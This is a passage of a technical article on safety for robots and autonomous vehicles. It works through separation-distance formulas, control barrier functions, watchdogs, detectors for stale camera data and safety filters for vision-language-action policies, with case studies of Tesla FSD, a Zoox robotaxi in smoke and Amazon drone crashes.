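Data age counts as reaction time because the person and the robot both keep moving while the data ages. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* likewise multiplies the delays of the sensor and the controller by the sum of the two speeds. If an engineer forgets the 0.2 seconds and sets the distance to 1.15 metres, the three allowances cannot make up for the omission. In the worst case, the robot is still moving at almost half a metre a second when it reaches the person.

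The formula now has more force than it did in 2016. ISO (2025) moved most of the specification's requirements into the standard ISO 10218-2 and put the separation distance in a normative annex, which anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new edition also has more detailed functional safety requirements. But it notes that the companion standard for robot makers excludes household consumer products and service robots that deal with the public, and companies hope to use VLA models in both.

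A robot can slow down instead of stopping when someone comes within 1.15 metres. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) rearranges the formula to find the highest safe speed at the current distance. When the person is 0.8 metres away, the robot in the example may move at up to 0.57 metres a second with current data, but only 0.08 metres a second with data 0.2 seconds old.

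The required distance depends on the speeds the engineer assumes. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that people in a small workspace approach at no more than 0.8 metres a second. With the paper's other values and steady braking, the required distance is about 0.35 metres. It would be 0.53 metres if people approached at 1.6 metres a second, the walking speed that the standard for placing light curtains prescribes.

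### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions apply the same idea to any condition an engineer can write as a formula. The engineer chooses a function h of the state that is positive or zero when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The states where h ≥ 0 form the safe set. A filter between the policy and the motors then accepts a command only if

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h,

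where α is a positive number. Far from the boundary of the safe set, h may fall quickly. Close to the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. A system that starts inside the safe set and always meets this condition stays inside.

Take the arm whose camera froze at the start of its reach and which kept moving at 0.3 metres a second. Suppose the conveyor frame is at 0.5 metres and the arm has to stay 5 cm away from it. Then h = 0.45 − position, and because h falls at the speed of the arm, the condition becomes

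speed ≤ α × (0.45 − position).

With α at 2 per second, the filter does not change the policy's command up to 0.3 metres, where the cup stands. At 0.4 metres it allows only 0.1 metres per second, and the arm never reaches 0.45 metres. The arm does not hit the frame, but it still knocks the cup over because the condition covers only the frame. The filter can keep the arm from hitting the frame because it gets the arm's position from the joint sensors, which still work.

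If a command breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest command that meets it. For an arm with several joints working around obstacles, finding that command is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve in milliseconds.

The guarantee assumes that the filter has the true state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend it to an estimate that may be off by up to ε. Their stricter condition is

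rate of change of h − ε × (c₁ + c₂ × size of the command) ≥ −α × h,

with every term computed from the estimate. The constants c₁ and c₂ measure how much an error in the state can distort the calculation. The second one matters when the effect of a command depends on the state. For example, the same forward command may take a mobile robot towards a wall or past it, depending on its heading, so large commands are riskier when the heading is uncertain. For the arm, c₁ equals α and c₂ is zero. An error of up to 5 cm therefore moves the boundary from 0.45 to 0.40 metres, and the speed limit at an estimated 0.3 metres falls from 0.3 to 0.2 metres a second.

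Dean and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt within limits. When they shifted the measured tilt by a constant amount, the Segway left the safe set under the ordinary filter but stayed inside it under the stricter one. The result was the same when a learned model estimated the tilt and position from camera images. The largest error in that run was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 that the stricter filter allowed for, so the proof did not cover that moment even though the Segway stayed safe.

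A large ε can also leave no command that meets the condition. Dean and colleagues describe the common remedy of letting the filter break the condition at a high penalty. The filter then always produces a command, but the guarantee no longer holds.

Late commands need a margin too. If a command takes effect after 0.2 seconds, the arm moves another 6 cm first, so the filter should apply the condition to where the arm will be by then. At 0.3 metres it would allow 0.18 metres a second instead of 0.3. Ignoring the delay is particularly risky at a high α, which lets the arm approach the boundary fast and brake late. With α at 10 per second, the filter starts slowing the arm 3 cm before the boundary, but the arm is already 3 cm past it when the first reduced command takes effect.

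The robot cannot predict a person's movement from its own commands, so the filter has to assume the worst, which is 32 cm in 0.2 seconds at a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) combines barrier functions with the separation distance. It defines h using the smallest predicted distance between person and robot during the robot's reaction time and braking. The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant during the stop, and the fixed allowance C covers jerky movements.

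### Watchdogs and checkers

A barrier doesn't work if the program that computes it has crashed. Engineers guard against this with a watchdog, a timer that stops the robot unless a program resets it in time. A motor controller might expect a command every 20 milliseconds and stop the arm after 100 milliseconds without one. If those 100 milliseconds are the longest delay in the chain, they count as reaction time and would add 26 cm to the separation distance in the example.

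A watchdog timer that resets on each command does not trip when the camera fails, because a program working through an action chunk still sends a command at every control step. The timer should reset only when a new image arrives. A driver that keeps republishing the last image will still reset it, unless the camera itself writes a counter into each image and the watchdog checks that the counter has changed.

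A watchdog checks only that messages arrive on time. To check the commands themselves, engineers pair the complex controller with a simple checker and a backup controller, an arrangement known as runtime assurance or the Simplex architecture. The checker accepts a command from the complex controller only if the backup could still bring the robot to a safe state after one more control step. A robot moving at 1.0 metre a second covers 0.02 metres in a 20-millisecond step. If it needs another 0.15 metres to stop, the checker has to hand over to the backup at least 0.17 metres before a wall, plus an allowance for measurement error.

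In this design, only the checker, the backup and the switch between them need the high reliability that standards demand. They should run on their own processor and power supply, because otherwise a single crash could disable both the controller and its checker. People also have to leave them switched on. The Uber test car in Tempe had a separate function of this kind, Volvo's built-in emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving.

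Some recent designs for VLA models use two loops. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes one in which a fast loop filters every command. A slow loop runs about once a second and uses large models to monitor the task and translate spoken rules into constraints. A walking person covers 1.6 metres between cycles of the slow loop, so the fast loop has to protect people.

### Tests on learned policies

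*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a barrier filter called AEGIS to the VLA model π0.5. A vision-language model identifies the object most likely to get in the way, and a detector and depth cameras locate it. The software encloses the object and the gripper in separate ellipsoids, and the filter keeps the two apart. In 1,600 simulated attempts with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path, π0.5 avoided collisions 17.1% of the time without AEGIS and 68.9% with it. Its success rate also rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm no longer knocked over objects that then hid the target.

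Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids enclose both, yet collisions occurred in almost a third of the attempts. They attribute the collisions mainly to the perception software, which sometimes picked the wrong object or made the ellipsoid too small. The ellipsoids were probably too small partly because the software removes outliers by discarding the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's centre, and some of those points may belong to the object. AEGIS also left the forearm unguarded.

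Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, used five ellipsoids to guard the gripper, wrist and forearm, and tracked the obstacle as it moved. Averaged over six conditions, five with a moving obstacle and one with a stationary obstacle, the filter reduced collisions from 65.6% to 27.3% of attempts and raised the rate of success without a collision from 29.4% to 50.4%. The benchmark counts any displacement of more than a millimetre as a collision. The share of attempts in which the arm touched the obstacle fell from 53.9% to 13.2%.

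Agarwal's tests also show how an old estimate affects a safety layer. In one condition, the obstacle moved 30 cm at 5 cm a second, and Agarwal varied how often the filter updated the obstacle's position.

| Updates of the obstacle's position | Attempts with a collision |
|---|---|
| Every 0.05 to 1 second | 22.8–24.8% |
| Every 2 seconds | 28.4% |
| Every 4 seconds | 30.0% |
| Never | 30.3% |
| No filter | 46.0% |

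Updates once a second look sufficient here because the obstacle was slow. It moved 5 cm in a second, which is about the tracker's typical error. A walking person covers that distance in about 0.03 seconds. In a separate test, Agarwal placed the obstacle 5 cm from where the filter had recorded it, and the filter kept only 27.6% of its benefit.

When a person carried the obstacle into the path of a real arm, the arm touched it in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without. The arm completed the task 11 times with the filter and 13 without. The difference in contacts is probably too large to be chance, but four tasks with four attempts each are a small sample. When no command meets all the conditions, Agarwal's filter carries out the policy's original command, so it offers no protection in those cases. A certified layer would need a fallback for them, though a fallback manoeuvre can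 also cause harm.

Building the constraints into the policy's action generation may work even better. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) reports 82.8% collision avoidance and 81.6% task success on the benchmark that Hu and colleagues created. But the protection is then part of the network's computation, so it is harder to argue that it is a simple function engineers can analyse separately.

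### What the layer itself depends on

Critics reply that a safety layer also relies on measurements, which can be wrong for the same reasons. This criticism applies to the research filters. On Agarwal's real arm, one external camera supplied both the policy and the filter. If that camera froze, the obstacle's tracked position and appearance would stay the same, so both of the tracker's plausibility checks would pass. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) goes further and takes the filter's constraints from the policy's own attention, the internal weights that show which parts of an image affect its output. As a result, the filter may well miss anything the policy misses.

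Functional safety engineers would answer that a proper safety layer has its own sensors with a much simpler job. A safety laser scanner only has to detect whether anything is inside a zone, so it does not need to recognise a glass or predict where a person will walk. Manufacturers can build it to test itself and to signal a stop when it fails. This approach works well for people entering a robot cell, but less well for a glass on a crowded table, because the scanner cannot tell the glass from the cup the robot is supposed to pick up.

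The stopping distance can be just as hard to establish. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) finds that established methods can evaluate the sensors and the safety controller, but the robot's response to a stop signal remains uncertified. How long a humanoid takes to stop depends on its balancing policy and where it is in its stride. The separation distance therefore depends on the kind of controller that the layer should not have to trust.

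Learned perception makes the error bounds doubtful as well. Dean and colleagues need a limit on the error in every state, and they acknowledge that machine learning research usually studies the average error instead. They model the limit as

error ≤ L × γ + σ / √n,

where n is the number of training examples within a distance γ of the current state, and L and σ are constants. Four times as many nearby examples halve the second part. In a situation unlike any in the training data, n is close to zero and the formula gives no useful limit.

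Time limits have the same problem. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that the separation distance has to account for the worst-case computing time and the effects of hardware faults. If a network normally takes 50 milliseconds but occasionally takes 250, the engineer has to use 250, which adds 52 cm to the separation distance in the example.

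A sensible compromise is to let learned perception add caution but never remove it. A network that recognises a glass can add a constraint, and the basic limits still apply if it misses the glass. However, factory operators have a reason to let perception remove caution. If a network can tell a person from an automated cart, the robot need not slow down for carts, but it will also not slow down for a person whom the network mistakes for a cart.

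### What the margins cost

Wide margins take up space and time. Increasing the separation distance from 1.15 to 1.67 metres more than doubles the area around the robot that has to stay clear. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) records where people actually stand and walk in a cell, proposes new zones and compares them with the old ones by cost, cycle time and floor space. A research filter can also interfere with the robot's task. In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, the share of attempts that avoided the obstacle but left the task unfinished rose from 1.5% to 21.9% when the filter guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm.

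Fresher data is one way to win the space back, since every tenth of a second saved is worth 26 cm in the example. Another is to allow contact but limit its force. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* describes this second option, in which the robot may touch a person as long as the energy it transfers stays below a threshold. For a simple spring-like contact, the highest speed is

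speed = maximum force / √(stiffness × combined mass),

where the stiffness is that of the body part, and 1 / combined mass = 1 / robot's mass + 1 / body part's mass. With a limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons a metre, and effective masses of 10 kg for the robot and 40 kg for the body part, the speed is 0.31 metres a second. This limit needs no estimate of where the person is, so a blind or frozen camera does not weaken it. But it makes the robot slow, and it does not make a knife in the gripper safe.

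Many other harms have little to do with speed or distance. An arm that moves slowly and keeps clear of everyone can still drop a heavy part on someone's foot or tip a pan of hot oil. ISO (2025) lists dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids, among the cases outside the scope of ISO 10218-2. Agarwal's filter is also limited, as it covers only objects that the robot should not touch at all.

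Engineers can add a limit for many of these harms. A spring can keep the gripper closed when the power fails, and a barrier function can restrict how far the arm tilts a full pan. These limits work regardless of which sensor failed, but somebody has to anticipate each harm and write a condition for it. That is feasible for a factory cell with one task, but much harder for a household robot that accepts any spoken instruction.

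## Can a robot tell that its input is old or false?

A speed limit protects people even if nobody notices that a camera has failed, but most other remedies work only after a program detects the fault. The robot can then switch to a second camera, drop the bad input from the policy or stop until somebody makes a repair. Programs can detect a stalled camera feed quite reliably and with little computation. They have much more trouble detecting that live, sharp images are late or misleading, and some false readings contain no detectable sign of error.

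### Checks on the feed

The simplest checks ignore what an image shows. One uses the counter that a camera can write into each image. If the number jumps from 1,042 to 1,045, two images were lost. If it stays at 1,042, the program is receiving the same image again, even if the driver has given it a new timestamp.

A checksum is a short number that the camera computes from all the pixel values and sends with the image. The receiving program repeats the computation, and a different result means the data changed on the way. With a 32-bit checksum, scrambled data passes by chance about once in 4.3 billion cases. An old image always passes because its checksum is still correct.

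A robot can detect that an image waited too long in a queue by checking its age against a limit, provided the timestamp records when the image was captured. It can't detect this delay from the camera's frame numbers, because late images still arrive in order.

If the camera does not number its images, the program can compare them. Cameras are noisy, so even two images of a motionless scene usually differ slightly in many pixels, and an exact copy is strong evidence of a freeze. Completely black or overexposed images are an exception, because every pixel may be at its lowest or highest value. A faulty driver might also cycle through its last four stored images, so the program should compare each new image with all those from the last second or so. It can do this quickly by storing their checksums.

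### Comparing the hand with the image

None of these checks detects live images that arrive late with fresh timestamps. To detect them, the robot needs a second measurement of the same motion. The joint sensors give the position of the hand, so the software can calculate where the hand should appear in the overhead image and compare that with where it actually appears.

Suppose the software can locate the hand in an image to within about 5 mm and raises an alarm at a difference of 15 mm. If the image freezes while the arm moves at 300 mm a second, the alarm comes after 0.05 seconds. At 10 mm a second it takes 1.5 seconds, but in both cases the arm has moved only 15 mm since the image froze. If the images are live but arrive a constant 0.2 seconds late, they show the hand 60 mm behind its true position when the arm moves at 300 mm a second, which triggers the alarm. At 50 mm a second the gap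 is 10 mm, so the alarm doesn't go off.

The comparison doesn't work while the arm stands still. If the image freezes while the arm waits for the next cup, neither the joint sensors nor the image shows any motion, even though the belt carries the cup 50 cm in two seconds. An engineer could mount a light on the gripper that blinks in a changing pattern. A frozen image would then show the wrong pattern even with the arm at rest, and the age of a live image could be measured by how far its pattern lags behind the light's.

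The table shows which check detects which fault on the arm.

| Fault | Number from the camera | Checksum | Timestamp | Comparison with earlier images | Comparison with the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last image resent, old timestamp | yes | no | yes | yes | if the arm moves |
| Last image resent, new timestamp | yes | no | no | yes | if the arm moves |
| Image damaged on the way | no | yes | no | no | sometimes |
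| Live images 0.2 s late, timestamped on arrival | no | no | no | no | if the arm moves fast enough |
| Camera tipped by one degree | no | no | no | no | just (1.7 cm) |
| Clear glass that no sensor registers | no | no | no | no | no |

If an empty tray and a tray holding a glass produce the same data from every sensor, any program that receives only this data has to give the same answer for both, so a better program would not change the last row. The constant lag that passes a Kalman filter's innovation test is a milder case of this problem, because a change of speed reveals it.

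### A detector built for old images

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActFovea*, build a monitor for VLA models around the comparison of hand and image. From the joint angles and recent actions, their software calculates where the gripper should appear in each camera image and where it should move next. It locates the gripper in the image and checks whether its position and movement fit. It also checks the timestamps, looks for missing motion near the gripper, and compares the image with recent ones to estimate how late it is. The software combines the results into a score between 0 and 1:

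risk = β × smoothed inconsistency + (1 − β) × current inconsistency + penalties.

The inconsistency is one minus the weighted agreement of the checks. The penalties cover lag, a missing camera and doubtful calibration. A larger β makes the score steadier but slower to react.

If the images are late, the software shifts them towards the gripper's calculated position, runs the policy on the shifted images and checks the actions before the arm carries them out. If the images have frozen, it stops the arm, sometimes after one small backward movement.

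Yu and colleagues tested the monitor with the VLA model π0 on 40 simulated LIBERO tasks, with 2,000 attempts for each method and fault. They compared the monitor with a simple rule that holds the arm still whenever the image is too old or repeats an earlier one. The table gives the success rates.

| Method | No fault | Images three frames late |
|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 93.0% | 76.2% |
| π0, computing new actions more often | 91.7% | 70.7% |
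| π0, holding still on old or repeated images | 93.1% | 0.0% |
| π0 with ActFovea | 93.8% | 86.0% |

The simple rule correctly detected that the images were late, but it did the most harm. It kept the arm still because the delay never ended, while π0 alone completed three quarters of the tasks on the same late images. A detector of old data therefore also needs a measure of how much the data's age affects the task.

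When both cameras froze for the rest of an attempt, π0 alone succeeded 3% of the time. With ActFovea, the arm came to a final stop in all 2,000 attempts. After the software detected the freeze, the arm carried out two actions on average, compared with 259 when Yu and colleagues switched off the stopping function. Neither count includes any movement on the frozen images before detection.

The simple rule held the arm still in 96.55% of its decisions, so it seems to have detected frozen images well. Yu and colleagues class it as leaving the robot unprotected in every one of these attempts, largely because it never formally ended the attempt, as their definition requires.

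The paper reports no separate false-alarm rate. The success rate without a fault did not fall, so false alarms can rarely have made a task fail, though some may have slowed the arm. All the tests were in simulation, and the two cameras always froze together. A freeze in only one camera could be harder to handle, because half of the input would still look normal.

### Detectors of task failure

Most runtime detectors for learned policies look for signs that the task is going wrong, whatever the cause. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) uses a small network to compute a failure score from the activity in a VLA model's last layer. The network learns from complete attempts labelled only as successes or failures. The detector can work across tasks because failures on quite different tasks produce similar activity. In one example, the activity moved into the region typical of failures when the robot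 dropped a pot.

A common measure for such a score is how often a randomly chosen failed attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. Averaged over four combinations of model and simulator, one version of SAFE reached 81.4% on the tasks it had trained on and 78.0% on new ones. For π0 on LIBERO, the figures were 73.5% and 73.3%, so the detector ranked about one pair in four incorrectly.

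*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector, FAIL-Detect, on successful attempts only. In the recommended version, a network learns to transform familiar observations into numbers that follow a bell curve. An unfamiliar observation produces numbers too large for that curve, and the score is the sum of their squares. When *SAFE* applied this score to VLA models, it reached 79.7% on familiar tasks and 71.0% on new ones. *SAFE* attributes the drop to overfitting and points out that an unfamiliar task is not necessarily a failing one.

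*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents FIPER, a method meant to distinguish unfamiliar situations from failures. It predicts failure when several observations in a row are unfamiliar and uncertainty about the next actions is high. It needs no examples of failure, and the paper reports earlier and more accurate predictions than existing methods. However, the tests covered only single-task policies.

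ActFovea was tested with late and frozen images, whereas SAFE, FAIL-Detect and FIPER were tested on detecting task failure. To test FAIL-Detect on a real robot, Xu and colleagues had a person pull at a towel while the robot was folding it. They also started with a crumpled towel, and in another task they used a green towel when the training data had only white and grey ones.

A frozen camera poses a different problem because its image looks familiar. In the frozen reach towards the cup, the policy may command 0.3 metres a second with little uncertainty, so both of FIPER's signals could stay low. FAIL-Detect also receives the state of the robot's body, so its score might rise when the image and the joint angles no longer match. But it uses only the last two observations, and early in the freeze the image and joint angles in these still match closely. SAFE's score might rise only after the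 arm has knocked something over. Somebody would have to test all three on sensor faults to find out.

### How false alarms add up

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can make a detector unusable. Suppose a detector checks the images ten times a second and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of checks. That is one false alarm every ten seconds on average, or 360 an hour. In a task that takes 30 seconds, the detector makes 300 checks, and if its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

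1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

The robot could avoid most false stops by waiting for five alarms in a row. If errors are independent, the chance that five given checks are all wrong is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, and the robot would stop for no reason about once in 32 years. But five checks take half a second, in which an arm moving at 0.3 metres a second travels 15 cm. The wait is longer if the detector sometimes misses a real fault. With a 90% chance of detection at each check, it takes about seven checks on average to get five alarms in a row. A camera that repeatedly freezes for 0.3 seconds at a time might never make the robot stop.

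In practice, a detector's errors are not independent, because their causes tend to last. Low sun through a window can cause false alarms for several seconds. Suppose the detector is still wrong in 1% of checks, but after one false alarm the next check has an 80% chance of also being wrong. A false alarm then starts in 0.2% of checks, and 0.8⁴, or 41%, of these last for at least five checks. The robot stops for no reason about every two minutes, instead of every 32 years as it would if errors were independent. If its camera really fails once in 100 hours of operation, there are about 3,000 false stops for every real one.

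SAFE and FAIL-Detect avoid part of this problem by limiting false alarms per attempt instead of per check. They record the scores of successful attempts and set a threshold for each moment of the task. If the engineer chooses a limit of 5%, at most 5% of new successful attempts should cross the threshold at any point. This limit holds even if errors within an attempt are correlated, because the calibration uses whole attempts. But it holds only if new attempts resemble the recorded ones, which is doubtful for a new task or different lighting. If an arm makes 60 successful attempts an hour, a 5% limit still allows three false alarms an hour.

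How many false alarms a robot can tolerate depends on how it responds to them. Wu and colleagues' event detector makes 15 checks a second, with 10% false alarms, and runs the policy after two alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, it would run the policy needlessly about every seven seconds, which would use some computing time and perhaps make movement less smooth. If the same settings triggered an emergency stop, they would bring a factory to a halt.

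### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) drives a car using only cameras, while the driver must stay ready to take over. The driver therefore needs a warning when the cameras no longer have a good view of the road. Tesla introduced software to detect this in 2021, when it began to phase out radar.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating this software since October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare and airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

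A late warning is of little use at high speed. At 30 metres a second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared travels about 109 metres before stopping. If the car ahead is stationary, the warning has to come at least 3.6 seconds before the driver would otherwise hit it. Waiting half a second to confirm the alarm would add another 15 metres.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to the company's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. This suggests that in the other six, the updated software would still have failed to detect the conditions, or that detecting them would not have prevented the crash.

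In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that can lead to a recall. The case covers about 3.2 million cars (NHTSA, 2026). It was still an engineering analysis in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that covers nearly everything anyone would need to know about a fault detector. NHTSA asked for the detector's thresholds, its counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. It also asked how much time passes between an obstruction first appearing, its detection, the alert and the handover to the driver, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. Tesla had until 12 August to answer.

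Two of NHTSA's questions concern false alarms. In 2024 Tesla changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and the agency asks why. A driver who is not watching the screen will probably miss a silent yellow message. The agency also asks about changes meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the detector miss more real cases. Reducing false alarms would be an understandable goal, since drivers tend to ignore a warning that is usually wrong.

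A detection rate cannot be calculated from the nine crashes, because NHTSA has not published how often the warning came in time or was a false alarm. The agency also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

### A robotaxi in smoke

A driverless car has no driver to warn, so its software has to respond to poor visibility. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox came to a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, with no cones blocking the road. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it back out, and firefighters then placed cones across two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt. The event took place in Las Vegas, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into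 heavy smoke*.

Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its cars in July. It describes the defect as a possible failure to "detect and respond to heavy smoke" and the new software as an enhancement of an existing ability. So the car already had some means of detecting smoke, but it did not work well enough here. The hard braking suggests that the software eventually reacted to something, but only once the car was inside the scene. The report's field for the cause is blank.

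Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records, but other companies have had related problems. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the top US car safety official had warned a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency workers. The Next Web says his complaints included cars that failed to recognise smoke and flares, and that he gave developers until the end of July to fix the problems.

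The camera feed in Las Vegas could have passed every check, because an image of smoke can be fresh, undamaged, correctly timestamped and accurate about what is in front of the camera. The danger is that the robot will treat the space behind the smoke as empty because no sensor has detected anything there.

Software can avoid this mistake without recognising smoke if it treats any space it cannot observe as possibly occupied and drives only as fast as it can stop within the visible distance. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car with 20 metres of visibility can drive at up to 13.6 metres per second, and one with 5 metres at up to 5.6. The software must also estimate the visible distance, and that estimate can be wrong. Steam from a manhole would also slow the car, even on an empty road.

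## Do more kinds of sensor make a robot safer?

Cameras, lidar and radar have different weaknesses. Low sun can blind a camera but barely affects a radar, which sends out its own radio waves. A car with all three can keep measuring the road when one of them fails, and a mismatch between their readings can reveal a fault that no single sensor would show. But each added sensor brings its own false readings and delays, and the software needs a way to handle conflicting readings. Accidents in poor visibility have happened both to cars with all three kinds of sensor and to cars with only cameras. A Zoox car, which has all three, drove into smoke, and the Teslas in the crashes that NHTSA is investigating relied on cameras alone.

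### The dispute over cameras alone

In August 2025, the head of Uber said that all of the company's self-driving partners combined cameras, radar and lidar. He thought this was the right solution but added that he could be proven wrong, according to Teslarati. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, disagreed in a post that Electrek (2025) quotes: "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention." He asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He argued that this ambiguity increases risk and that Tesla made its cars safer by turning off their radars.

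Musk gave no figures for this. He also claimed that sensor disagreement was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways, but Futurism notes that Waymo had been testing them on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel and no paying passengers. Tesla engineers reportedly tried to persuade Musk to keep the radar. Still, his question about which sensor to trust when they disagree is fair, and any car with several kinds of sensor needs an answer.

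Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argued the opposite in a 2026 talk. He said people drive with their eyes, so cameras are a reasonable choice for a system that only has to match or assist a human driver. But for a driverless car that should be much safer than a person, he said, "weak sensing" makes the safety curve flatten out "way too early" (TechRadar, *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*). He gave the example of a Waymo car that drove itself back to the depot after a branch caught in its wipers and blocked a camera. A year earlier, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard engineering, had called lidar and radar important to safety "under all conditions" (Mathews, 2025, *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*).

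Fan and colleagues, engineers at Zoox, similarly write that combining the three kinds of sensor lets cars "better understand their environment across diverse operating conditions", but their study shows how badly the combination can fail.

Dolgov also said that the different kinds of sensor are "not backups to each other", according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. He meant that each contributes something the others lack. A camera can detect the colour of a traffic light, a lidar measures distance precisely, and a radar measures speed directly. These differences are a good reason to have all three, but they limit how far one sensor can make up for another's failure. If the camera system misclassifies a red light as green, the lidar and radar cannot correct the error. They can replace a blocked camera only in tasks that all three can do, such as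 finding a large object in the road.

Crash statistics do not settle whether more kinds of sensor make a car safer. TechRadar cites figures that put the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis at three times that of human drivers, even with a monitor at the wheel, while Waymo's data suggest that its cars are 17 times safer. But the two companies also differ in their software, maps, routes and experience. Waymo had driven about 220 million miles without anyone at the wheel, compared with about 380,000 for Tesla. A fair test would compare the same car and software with and without the extra sensors, after training the software separately for each set of sensors.

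### Two drones that switched off their motors

Two crashes at Amazon's drone range in Pendleton, Oregon, are more direct evidence for using a second kind of sensor. On 16 December 2024, an MK30 delivery drone dropped a package at a dummy house and flew back to its landing pad. At 217 feet (66 metres), it cut the power to its six propellers, and the fall destroyed it. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 metres).

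Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's report on NTSB documents, attributes both crashes to false lidar readings. The lidar was supposed to measure the drone's height above the ground, but its false readings caused the software to register a landing and shut off the motors. A fall from 66 metres takes about four seconds, which leaves little time to correct the error.

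The false readings followed a software update. According to Bloomberg, the NTSB said the update had made the lidar more susceptible to rain, and DroneDJ (2025) writes that it had made the sensors more sensitive. The role of rain is in doubt. Bloomberg describes light rain during the flights, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. A copy of an NTSB record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* gives the probable cause as "An improper altitude indication from a recent software update" and does not mention rain. The update is therefore the better-supported explanation. If the weather was dry, the fault was arguably worse, because it could appear in ordinary conditions.

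Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs under the drone that the ground pushes in when it lands. One person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the MK27 registered a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed. At 66 metres, both switches would have been extended, so a false lidar reading alone would not have registered as a landing. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. Bloomberg could not establish why, but one of its sources suggested the change was linked to how the new drone delivers. The MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet, whereas Amazon designed the MK27 to land in customers' gardens.

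Amazon called Bloomberg's report "misleading", and its spokesperson said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than its predecessors. Amazon has a point about the design as a whole, because switches can break or jam with mud, and two jammed switches would outvote a correct lidar. But if the two-of-three rule worked as Bloomberg's source described, it would have kept the motors running in these two flights.

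Spare sensors do not make a robot safer if the software does not use them when making safety-critical decisions. US aviation documents describe Amazon's MK30 drone as having "redundancy for critical systems", yet false lidar readings could apparently shut off its motors without confirmation from another sensor. Amazon later said that the drone now uses several sensor inputs so that a single false lidar reading cannot cause an accident. The US aviation regulator approved changes to how the drone measures altitude in March 2025, and Amazon resumed deliveries.

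### How much a vote can help

Suppose each of three sensors has a probability of 0.001 of giving a false landing signal during a flight. With a two-of-three rule, the motors stop in the air only if at least two of the signals are false. If the faults are independent, the probability of this is

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

or three in a million flights. With a single sensor it would be 1,000 in a million.

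The weak point of this calculation is independence. A common-cause failure is a single event, such as rain or a software update, that makes several sensors fail together. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's faults come from events that affect all three. The probability becomes

0.0001 + 3 × 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001,

or about 100 in a million. Almost all of it comes from the first term, which does not depend on how many sensors take part in the vote. The table shows the expected number of false shutdowns in a million flights.

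| Rule | All faults independent | A tenth of faults affect every sensor |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two of three sensors | 3 | 102 |
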